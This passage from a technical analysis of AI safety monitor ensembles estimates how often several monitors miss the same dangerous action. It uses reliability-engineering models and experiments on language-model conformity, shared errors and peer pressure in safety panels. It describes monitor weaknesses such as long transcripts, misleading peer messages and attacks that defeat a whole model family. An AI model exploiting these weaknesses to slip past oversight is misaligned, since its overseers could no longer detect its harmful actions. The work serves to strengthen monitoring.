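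The trade-off cannot apply to monitors that judge separately, but they can still fail together. Five unconnected nodes with strengths between 1.9 and 2.1 all fail at stresses between 1.01 and 1.17 because their strengths are so similar. If the influence graph has no arrows, an assessor can set aside the network model and concentrate on what the monitors share.

The second check is panel size. As the five-node example showed, regular and disordered networks hardly differ in so small a group. A ring of three links every monitor to every other, and a ring of four lacks only the two diagonals. Which monitor is at the centre still matters in a small panel. If four monitors report to a fifth that makes the final decision, the fifth monitor's mistakes matter far more than those of any other.

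The third check is whether a monitor's past state affects its next judgment. In Eom's model, a node's next value depends on its current one, so a collapsed node stays collapsed even after the stress has eased somewhat. A monitor that judges each case separately carries no state from one case to the next. It may miss a lot when transcripts are very long, perhaps suddenly beyond a certain length, but it should do as well as before on the next short one.

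However, a group can have a memory even if its members don't. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model, that chose between two opinions. At each step the program picked one agent at random, told it what the others currently supported and asked for its choice. The agents remembered nothing between steps, so the list of current opinions acted as the group's memory. Some groups kept their initial majority opinion, even though groups that started evenly split always settled on the other one. When the researchers slowly changed the outside pressure and then reversed it, the group switched at a different point on the way back, an effect called hysteresis.

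Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described almost all of the agents' choices. The probability of choosing the first opinion was

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own preference. The group comes to rest where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. This equation can have two stable solutions if conformity is strong and the preference is weak.

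If β = 2, h = 0.2 and the first opinion represents the correct verdict, an agent that sees an even split gives the correct verdict 69% of the time. But the group also has a stable state at m = −0.87, in which about 94% of the agents are wrong. If the same formula holds for a panel of only five, a panel that starts unanimously wrong needs 94 individual updates on average before a majority is right. That is about 19 updates per monitor, and few panels will discuss a case for that long.

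De Marzo and colleagues studied political and social opinions, so we can infer little about monitoring from their numbers. But the mechanism could apply to any panel whose members see each other's current verdicts. The memory check should therefore cover the whole ensemble, including shared notes, backlogs and lists of earlier verdicts. If the system clears all of these between cases, a wrong consensus on one case cannot carry over to the next.

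### Experiments on language models that influence one another

Several experiments have measured how language models affect one another's answers, but none raises a shared stress step by step to see when the group collapses, so none tests Eom's trade-off directly. They also used models well behind the best current ones, so the percentages could be quite different for newer monitors.

The experiments closest to Eom's in design use the naming game, in which pairs of agents score points for choosing the same word. They are the least like monitoring because no word is correct, so the game measures agreement rather than accuracy. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. Four networks had short paths and little clustering, and the other four had longer paths and tighter clusters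 or more central agents. Each agent remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

Which networks settled faster depended on the size of the agents' memory. With a memory of 10, the clustered networks took 190 rounds and the others 615. With a memory of 2, the clustered networks took 926 rounds and the others 419. But the clustered networks often settled on several words, because different neighbourhoods agreed on different ones. This resembles Eom's finding that a collapse spreads only as far as the shortcuts reach. The results also show that a network's shape can matter with as few as 16 agents, so the argument from panel size holds only for very small ensembles.

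Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran the game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents, which was feasible because they replaced live models with tables of each model's choice probabilities. For one model, agents with four neighbours took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as agents who could all interact. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long. More links did not always help agents agree, though. For one pair of words, another model's agents never agreed when everyone could interact, but always did in two of the sparser networks. This effect disappeared when the researchers kept reshuffling the agents' neighbours, so it depended on agents keeping the same neighbours and not just on the number of links.

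Fact-checking is closer to monitoring because the answers can be wrong. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge 448 real claims as true or false. In some groups, the agents reported to a central agent, directly or through intermediaries. In others, each agent exchanged judgments for up to ten rounds, either with two to five neighbours in a ring or with all the other agents.

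After each round, a formula combined every agent's judgment with those of its neighbours, weighted by each one's stated confidence. A setting called α determined how much weight an agent's own judgment received. A single GPT-4o agent was right 70% of the time. With α = 0.75, groups of these agents were right 79% of the time when each agent had two neighbours and 85% when all were connected. The fully connected groups also agreed sooner, after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1.

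The drawback was that the group sometimes agreed on a wrong answer with high confidence, which Han and colleagues call a "wrong-but-sure" cascade. These cascades became more common when agents had more links and when they gave less weight to their own judgment. For monitoring, this may matter more than the gain in accuracy, because a confident, unanimous mistake gives a human reviewer no sign that the case is difficult, whereas a split vote does.

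It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the network's shape, because adding links in Han and colleagues' model also increases the total influence on each agent. Their formula adds up the neighbours' influence, whereas Eom divides the coupling by the number of neighbours. Suppose that an agent with a confidence of 0.9 thinks a claim is false, and its neighbours, each with a confidence of 0.8, think it is true. With α = 0.75 and two neighbours, the agent's score is 0.63, above the cut-off of 0.5, so it keeps its answer. With six neighbours, the score falls to 0.36 and the agent changes its answer.

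Agents could still influence one another at α = 1, the setting that Han and colleagues call fully independent. The formula left out the neighbours at this setting, but the agents still read their neighbours' reports before answering, and fully connected GPT-4o groups agreed after only 2.9 rounds. Basing an influence graph on what each monitor reads is safer than basing it on how the system's designers describe the voting rule.

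The groups with a central agent show how easily what monitors share can be confused with how they influence one another. A central GPT-3.5 agent agreed with 81% of the reports from other GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, even though the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that the central agent was more receptive to reasoning like its own. That may be true, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes even if they never communicate, so part of the gap probably comes from the shared model.

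*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied panels of three and seven language-model judges, about the size of a real ensemble. The judges read a debate about a scientific or technological claim, chose the answer they believed and then either voted or discussed it for three rounds. The researchers instructed some judges to start from a correct belief about the topic and the rest from a false one. Assigning beliefs makes the disagreements more artificial than those between real monitors, but it also makes the judges' influence on one another easy to see.

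In panels of three copies of the same model, discussion lowered the accuracy of well-informed judges from 97% to 85% and raised that of misinformed judges from 4% to 15%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Eom's coupling term also helps weak nodes and harms strong ones. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave in 54% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

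In panels of seven with different models and assigned personal backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, although that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which helped. Discussion may also help less on simple yes-or-no questions. In *SLMJury*, which tested only one debate format, no debate among judges beat the strongest judge working alone.

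*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports the experiment most like monitoring. Six open models labelled prompts, conversations and descriptions of actions as safe or unsafe, with 200 items from each of six datasets. Each model judged every item alone, then again after a message in which six peers either gave the wrong answer or abstained. The researchers wrote the peers' responses, so the six models never saw each other's verdicts.

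| | Peers abstain | Peers give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, average model | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| False alarms, majority vote | 43.0% | 100% |
| Misses, average model | 8.2% | 22.1% |
| Misses, majority vote | 6.3% | 7.7% |

The message made the panel flag every harmless item, but it barely increased joint failures because the models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time and to "safe" only 17% of the time. Relying on this asymmetry would be risky. When the message came from a supposed senior colleague who wrongly called a harmful item safe, two of the models never changed their correct verdicts, but one dropped 99% of them. An arrow from a senior reviewer to a monitor therefore needs its own test.

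Influence in this experiment was also gradual, whereas Eom's nodes jump from one state to the other at a threshold. One wrong peer raised the share of models switching to "unsafe" by about 12 points, and the share kept rising with more wrong peers, reaching 96% with six.

The misleading message is best treated as a shared stress, since all six models received the same one and none could respond to the others. Hu and Qu's figures support this. They took each model's false-alarm rate under the message and calculated how often a majority would wrongly flag a harmless item if the models otherwise erred independently. They predicted 100% and observed 100%. With abstaining peers, they predicted 43.9% and observed 43.0%. The calculation failed only when the models judged alone, where they predicted 8.6% but observed 21.6%. Hu and Qu attribute this gap to items that were difficult for several models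 at once.

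## Calculating joint failure for monitors that do not influence one another

Pumps, valves and flight software fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and engineers have developed three ways to calculate how often. All three leave out any influence between components, so they suit an ensemble whose influence graph has no arrows.

### The beta factor

The simplest method divides each component's failures into common-cause failures, which it assumes defeat all the components at once, and independent failures. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, traces the method to a 1974 model from the nuclear industry and identifies 20 versions. The method is now the default in many industries because the international safety standard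 IEC 61508 includes it.

Suppose that β is 0.1 for the five monitors that each miss 5% of cases. A shared cause then defeats all five in 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of cases. In the other 99.5%, each monitor misses independently with probability q = (0.05 − 0.005)/0.995, or about 4.5%, which keeps its total at 5%. All five miss with probability

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452⁵ ≈ 0.0050002.

Nearly all of this joint failure probability comes from the shared cause, so using ten monitors instead of five would not reduce it. It is 16,000 times the probability for independent monitors.

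The effect of β depends on the combining rule. Under a majority vote, joint failures rise from 0.12% of cases to 0.59%. If every monitor must flag a case to stop it, they fall from 22.6% to 21.1%, because fewer cases have at least one miss when the misses overlap. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, found the same pattern in simulations of three-component systems. Dependence made a system less reliable if it needed only one working component and more reliable if it needed all three. Results were mixed for systems that needed two.

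An assessor can estimate β from records of past failures, or from a checklist that scores protections such as physical separation and staff training, but neither method is precise. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4, which would mean that between 0.35% and 2% of cases would get past all five monitors. Berg, Görtz and Kesten, in *Methods for the treatment of common cause failures in redundant systems*, note that nuclear plants have seen few failures of whole groups, so analysts have to extrapolate from partial failures in a way that is "extremely difficult to verify". AI monitors are easier to study than valves because a developer can run all of them on thousands of staged attacks in a day, but staged attacks may not resemble real ones.

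The beta factor model cannot represent a cause that defeats only three monitors out of five, so it tends to be too pessimistic about large groups. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the original model works well for two components but, for larger groups, predicts lower reliability than engineers observe.

The beta-factor model can also be too optimistic, because β may not stay constant. Littlewood suggests that improving individual components might not reduce their common failures, but found little hard evidence either way. Suppose developers halve each monitor's miss rate from 5% to 2.5% by correcting mistakes that only that monitor makes. All five monitors still miss 0.5% of cases together, so β has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. An assessor who kept the old β would wrongly predict a joint miss rate of 0.25%.

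### Shared components and a floor on the miss rate

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply the beta factor to AI agents that audit other agents. They break the shared cause down into the components that the systems have in common, such as the base model, the tools and the hosting. Each shared component c makes every auditor miss a fault with probability γ_c, independently of the other components. The probability that at least one of them does so is

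γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)(1 − γ₃)…

with one bracket for each shared component. If none does, each auditor misses the fault independently with probability q. The fault therefore escapes k auditors with probability

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the first does not change, so the escape probability never falls below γ however many auditors an organisation adds.

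This formula gives γ from a list of shared items, provided that someone can estimate each γ_c. Suppose a shared base model causes all five monitors to miss 0.3% of cases, and a shared prompt and a shared log each cause them to miss 0.1%. Then γ = 1 − 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.5%. Writing a different prompt for each monitor would reduce γ by about a fifth, but adding a hundred monitors with the same three items would not reduce it. Two monitors that had nothing in common and missed independently would both miss only 0.25% of cases, which is fewer than any number of monitors that share all three items would miss together.

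Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their parameters are declared, not measured. They set β at 0.90 for auditors that share the agent's model family, prompts and tools, 0.70 for a different version of the model, and 0.05 for a mix of vendors combined with a fixed rule-based check. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, the lowest possible rates at which all the auditors miss the same fault are 9%, 7% and 0.5%. Only their value for a different vendor, 0.46, draws on data. They derived it from the finding that nine language-model judges were worth about two independent votes, but those judges were rating answers, not auditing agents. The expected β for diverse programmable electronics under IEC 61508 is roughly 0.005 to 0.05, so 0.46 would be poor by engineering standards.

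Their best-known figure depends heavily on these choices. In their model, an internal audit that uses a second agent from the same family finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This is the product of a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches a fault, which follows from β = 0.90, and an assumed 60% chance that the team reports it. Within the ranges they consider plausible, the result runs from 2.0% to 15.7%. It is more certain that joint failure has a floor than how high that floor is, because an attack that works on every model in a family would defeat any number of monitors from that family.

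When auditors share no components, γ is zero and the formula reduces to the one for fully independent failures. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this is an assumption. Auditors with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases, and software engineers have a theory of such joint failures.

### The difficulty function

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system takes a vote on their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently, contrary to what the method's supporters expected.

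Their model gives every input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all programs teams might have written that would fail on x. For monitors, θ(x) is the probability that a monitor picked at random from those a developer might have built would miss case x. If a developer picks two monitors independently, both miss case x with probability θ(x)². The average of θ(x)² over the cases that arrive in practice, written E[θ²], is the overall probability that both miss.

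The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. By definition,

Var θ = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − 2E[θ]E[θ] + E[θ]² = E[θ²] − E[θ]²,

and rearranging gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var θ.

If the two monitors failed independently, the probability that both miss a case would be E[θ]². The actual probability is E[θ]² plus the variance of θ. Because a variance cannot be negative, two monitors picked in this way miss the same case at least as often as they would under independence, and exactly as often only if all cases are equally difficult.

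For the monitors that never missed the easiest 90% of cases and had a 50% chance of missing each of the rest, the average θ is 0.05. If their misses were independent, a pair would miss 0.05² = 0.25% of cases. The variance of θ is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, which adds 2.25 percentage points. The pair therefore misses 2.5% of cases, ten times the rate under independence, even though the monitors share no components and do not communicate.

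A program with a fault will normally fail every time it receives the same input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that probabilities still apply because it is uncertain which inputs will arrive. The same reasoning covers a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. If a monitor's verdict varies from run to run, that only adds a second source of chance.

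Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions built by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method has its own difficulty function, so the probability that both versions fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose that monitor A reads commands, monitor B reads the agent's reasoning, and each misses half of its own hardest 10% of cases and nothing else. Together they miss 2.5% of all cases if the same cases are hard for both, 0.25% if the two sets overlap only by chance, and none if the sets never overlap. Littlewood describes deliberately different designs as a way, at least in theory, to make joint failure rarer than it would be if the monitors failed independently. An assessor choosing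 a second monitor should therefore look for one that finds different cases hard, even if its overall miss rate is somewhat higher.

To use either formula, the assessor needs results from several monitors on the same cases, and those cases must vary in difficulty as much as the real ones do. If the test set has too few hard cases, the assessor will underestimate the variance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the theory as essentially conceptual because its results depend on this variance, which is hard to estimate. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that the two theories describe the average pair of versions, whereas an operator relies on one specific pair. A given pair of monitors may be much better or worse than the average.

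### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence supports the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran those 27 on a million more cases and compared the 241 results that each produced per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

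The programs were good. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in a thousand. But they failed together far too often:

| Versions failing on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

That makes 1,255 cases with more than one failure. If the versions failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126, which is 100 standard deviations lower. We would also expect fewer than one case with three or more failures in the million, but there were 704.

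About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer when rounding matters. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so the faults can't be explained by one university's teaching or by contact between classmates.

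The result led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process, tested the programs too little and chosen too small a problem. Avizienis and a colleague reported that identical faults were rare in their own study of six versions.

Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers these points. Their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The students did their own testing, and their programs also had to pass the 200 cases to enter the experiment. Counting identical faults also does not show whether programs fail together. Some joint failures in the experiment occurred because the same inputs happened to trigger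 different faults in unrelated parts of the programs. A NASA study of 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing about independence, because the critics' six-version study never tested it statistically. It does not settle whether a stricter process would reduce joint failures, since nobody had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program and did not call the method useless. According to their reply, groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of cases, roughly one-eighteenth of the average rate for a single version, so voting helped a great deal. But multiplying failure rates, which assumes independence, would have predicted a rate of about 0.0001%, nearly 40 times too low.

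Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, because language models have made them easy to write. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that AI systems are in a worse position than the 27 programs because they often share the same model, while the programs arrived at the same mistakes separately. This is plausible, but the figures from those programs don't measure how large the effect is for monitors.

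Even if monitors were independent, proving it would be nearly impossible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption when the required reliability is extremely high. To show with 95% confidence that five monitors jointly miss at most 3 in 10 million dangerous cases, a developer would need to test about 10 million such cases without a joint miss.

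### The common load model

The difficulty function does not explain what makes a case difficult. The common load model replaces difficulty with a stress that all the components face. Mankamo (2017), in *Extended Common Load Model*, describes the method, which dates from the 1970s, and a later extension for nuclear plants with large groups of identical valves or control rods. Component i fails when the common stress S exceeds its own resistance Rᵢ. The probability that m particular components all fail is

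P(m) = ∫ f(s) F(s)ᵐ ds

where f(s) is the probability density of the stress and F(s) is the chance that a component's resistance is below s. In words, take one level of stress, calculate the chance that all m components fail at that level as if they were independent, and average over the levels of stress that occur.

Similar resistances make joint failure likelier. Suppose that monitors begin to miss things when a transcript is too long. If their limits range from 20,000 to 200,000 words, a transcript of 100,000 words defeats some monitors and leaves others working. If all the limits lie between 95,000 and 105,000 words, a transcript long enough to defeat one monitor will usually defeat most of them. The model expresses this as a correlation:

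correlation = variance of stress / (variance of stress + variance of resistance).

Statisticians call this correlation latent because it is between the hidden quantities that determine whether each monitor misses. It rises towards 1 as the resistances become more alike.

In this example, stress (S) is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The monitors' resistances (R) are normally distributed on the same scale, with a mean of 2.60 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The variances are 1 and 1.5, so the latent correlation is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The difference S − R has a mean of −2.60 and a standard deviation of √2.5 = 1.58. It is above zero 5% of the time, so each monitor misses 5% of cases on average.

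At a fixed stress s, a monitor misses with probability Φ((s − 2.60)/1.22), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a stress of two standard deviations, this probability is about 31%, so all five monitors miss with probability 0.312⁵, or 0.3%. At three standard deviations, it is 63%, and all five miss in about 10% of cases.

| Stress, in standard deviations | One monitor misses | A majority misses | All five miss |
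|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0.005% | 1 in 700 million |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.75% | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 98% | 51% |
| Average over all cases | 5% | 1.5% | 0.07% |

Stress is more than two standard deviations above the mean in only 2.3% of cases, but these account for more than nine-tenths of the cases that all five monitors miss. A thousand test cases at ordinary stress would probably show no joint misses under the any-flag rule, and an assessor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the monitors were independent.

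Joint failure is much more likely when the monitors are more alike. Reducing the standard deviation of the resistances from 1.22 to 0.5, and lowering their mean to 1.84 so that each monitor still misses 5%, doubles the latent correlation to 0.8. The share of cases that all five miss rises sixteenfold, from 0.07% to 1.1%.

The latent correlation is higher than the correlation an assessor would observe between the monitors' misses. In the example with a latent correlation of 0.4, a monitor misses 19% of the cases that another has missed, compared with 5% of all cases. If each miss is recorded as 1 and each catch as 0, the correlation between two monitors is only 0.15. An assessor who used 0.15 as the model's latent correlation would seriously underestimate joint failure.

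In Mankamo's analysis of ten pilot valves at the Finnish nuclear reactors Olkiluoto 1 and 2, each valve had an estimated 4% chance of failing when needed, and the model put the chance of all ten failing at about 0.1%. If the valves failed independently, that chance would be about one in 100 trillion. A model with one normal distribution of stress could not reproduce the pattern of failures in large groups, so Mankamo's extension adds a second distribution for extreme loads, such as environmental shocks, hidden design faults and systematic maintenance errors. The extreme loads account for more than 95% of the 0.1%. The ordinary loads, which have the same correlation of 0.40 as in the monitor example, contribute about 0.004%.

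The figures for the five monitors could be too low for the same reason. A normal distribution makes very high stress extremely rare, but a new attack or a faulty model update might put every monitor under extreme stress much more often.

The data are also weakest for extreme loads. Mankamo's estimate for the valves rests on 34 tests and real demands. Analysts can count an event as a fraction when it is unclear how many components it would have disabled, and the record for all ten valves failing adds up to one-twentieth of an event. The 0.1% therefore comes from a fitted curve, not from an observed frequency.

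An assessor does not need to know what the stress was to fit the model, only how many monitors missed each case. This makes it easy to overlook that one scale of stress may not suit every monitor. Long transcripts may cause a language model to miss cases without affecting a rule engine, while an unfamiliar command may do the reverse. Using one scale for both would overstate how often they fail together. The basic model also treats the monitors as interchangeable, so a panel of very different monitors needs a separate distribution of resistance for each type.

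### What the three methods have in common

Difficulty and stress play the same role in the mathematics. Let θ now stand for the chance that a monitor misses, given whatever all the monitors face in that case. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, they face an input, and θ is its difficulty. In the common load model, they face a stress S, and θ is F(S). Once the input or stress is fixed, the monitors miss independently, so the chance that all n miss is θⁿ. Averaging over everything they might face gives

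P(all n miss) = E[θⁿ].

Littlewood points out that Eckhardt and Lee's theory matches a 1987 hardware model by Hughes, in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. If one of two pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too, even though neither pump has affected the other. In the same way, one monitor's miss is evidence that the case is hard, so another monitor is more likely to miss it too.

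The common-shock version of the beta factor also fits the formula. In it, θ is 1 with probability γ, when a shared cause defeats every monitor, and q otherwise. The methods therefore differ only in how they spread θ between easy and hard cases, but this can change the joint failure probability considerably. The table compares the methods when each monitor misses 5% of cases. With β = 0.15, a pair of monitors misses the same case as often as in the common load example.

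| Method | A given pair both miss | All five miss | A majority misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.25% | 0.00003% | 0.12% |
| Beta factor, β = 0.15 | 0.94% | 0.76% | 0.83% |
| Common load, latent correlation 0.4 | 0.94% | 0.07% | 1.5% |

The beta factor and common load models agree on how often a pair of monitors both miss, but the beta factor makes it eleven times more likely that all five miss. For a majority vote, the beta factor gives the lower chance of failure. It concentrates the shared misses in a few cases that all five monitors miss, whereas the common load model also produces many cases that only three or four miss. The beta factor is the more cautious choice when any one flag stops an action, but it can underestimate the risk of failure under a majority vote.

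Ghanem and Al-Bander report a similar comparison for auditors that each miss 10% of faults. They matched their common-shock model to one in which difficulty varies smoothly, so that a pair of auditors together misses 4.94% of faults in both models. Three auditors together miss 4.65% of faults in the common-shock model and 3.20% in the other. With nine auditors, the figures are 4.64% and 0.94%, and the second keeps falling toward zero as more auditors are added. Data on pairs cannot show which model is right, so an assessor also needs to count how often three or more monitors miss the same case. Correlations measured between pairs of language models have the same limitation.

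In these models, as with Ariane's inertial units, monitors can suddenly fail together without influencing one another. In the common load example, a majority misses 0.75% of cases at one standard deviation of stress and 73% at three. The change is sharper with the more similar monitors, whose latent correlation is 0.8. A majority of them misses about 0.1% of cases at one standard deviation and 99% at two and a half.

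If each monitor's resistance is fixed instead of random, the monitors fail from weakest to strongest, as Eom's nodes do without coupling. In these models, working monitors do not help a weak one last longer, and every monitor works again as soon as the stress drops below its resistance. Delayed failure and slow recovery, unlike a steep rise in joint misses, would therefore be evidence of coupling or memory.

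## Measuring how often monitors make the same mistakes

The calculations so far all relied on an assumption about how the monitors' misses overlap. An assessor can measure the overlap by running every monitor on the same labelled cases, meaning cases already sorted into dangerous and harmless. The monitors have to classify the cases without seeing one another's verdicts, or the results will mix shared weaknesses with the monitors' influence on one another.

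### From verdicts to an effective number

Dangerous and harmless cases need separate calculations, because monitors that miss the same attacks may raise false alarms about quite different things. For the dangerous cases, the assessor writes 1 for each case that a monitor missed and 0 for each one it caught. This list of ones and zeros is the monitor's error vector. The correlation between two error vectors is

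ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' miss rates and p₁₂ is the share of cases that both miss. It is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 dangerous cases, A misses 50, B misses 80 and both miss 20. Independent monitors would both miss about 4. The correlation is (0.02 − 0.004)/0.059, or 0.27, and B misses 40% of the cases that A misses, compared with 8% of all cases.

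When two monitors have very different miss rates, their misses can overlap heavily even if the correlation is near zero. The human testers in Anthropic's test missed 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, yet the correlation is only 0.09. If they had missed all 116, it would have been 0.14. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report correlations as a share of the highest value that the two error rates allow. In this case, the share is 62%.

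The next step is to average the correlation over all pairs and convert it into an effective number of monitors, which is how many independent monitors would carry the same information. If each verdict has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of k verdicts has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent verdicts has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

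Five monitors with an average correlation ρ of 0.15 are equivalent to 5/1.6, or about 3.1, independent ones. As the number of monitors k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 6.7 here, so a thousand monitors would be equivalent to fewer than seven independent ones.

Finally, the assessor counts the cases missed by no monitor, by one, and so on up to all of them, as Knight and Leveson did for their programs. Even if none of 1,000 dangerous cases gets past every monitor, the true rate at which all of them miss a case could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. All of this requires labels, although Gorbett and colleagues also devised a consistency check that catches some shared errors without them.

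### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this procedure to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its label differed from the most common human one.

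The nine judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, so the effective number of independent judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. An average group of five of these judges had an effective number of 1.96. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number above 2.6.

If the judges had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the thousand items. They were all wrong on 51 and all right on 290. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same error patterns. With one exception, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as weighting each judge by its accuracy, recovered at most 11% of that shortfall on any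 dataset. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a majority vote on another.

The effective number barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' output more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. An accurate panel can have as few independent votes as an inaccurate one. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, the majority was right 93% of the time, but the effective number was only 1.99.

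Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. If most people misread a pair of sentences and the models read it correctly, the method records up to nine errors at once. This probably doesn't explain much, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.67. Label errors matter more for Kohli's comparison with people, which puts panels of ten humans at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The humans' most common answer counted as correct, so the test could not record a mistake that most people shared.

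Kohli also attributes only 7% of the accuracy shortfall to difficult items, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. The difficulty function would count an item as hard if language models found it hard, even if people found it easy. Since the judges never communicated, none of the overlap in their errors comes from coupling.

Correlations can be even higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast events, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But some of this correlation comes from the task itself, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong at once.

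### Why different model families help so little

Choosing monitors from different developers may only slightly reduce shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found similarly small differences among 15 models. The averages were 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on one mix of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

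Gorbett and colleagues worked out what such a reduction is worth. They gave 15 open models from five families a large set of true and false claims and measured false agreement, which is the share of false claims that two models both accept. The equivalent for monitors is a dangerous action that both let through. Rearranging the correlation formula gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

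The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

The comparison between families used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to classify claims as true or false from a model's internal activity. Pairing probes from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it cut false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

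One reason is that two of the families contained a single model each. Those two models were less accurate than average, and they could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the correlation for the first type of probe fell from 0.36 to 0.30, and false agreement divides up as follows:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlated errors | 4.9% | 3.8% |
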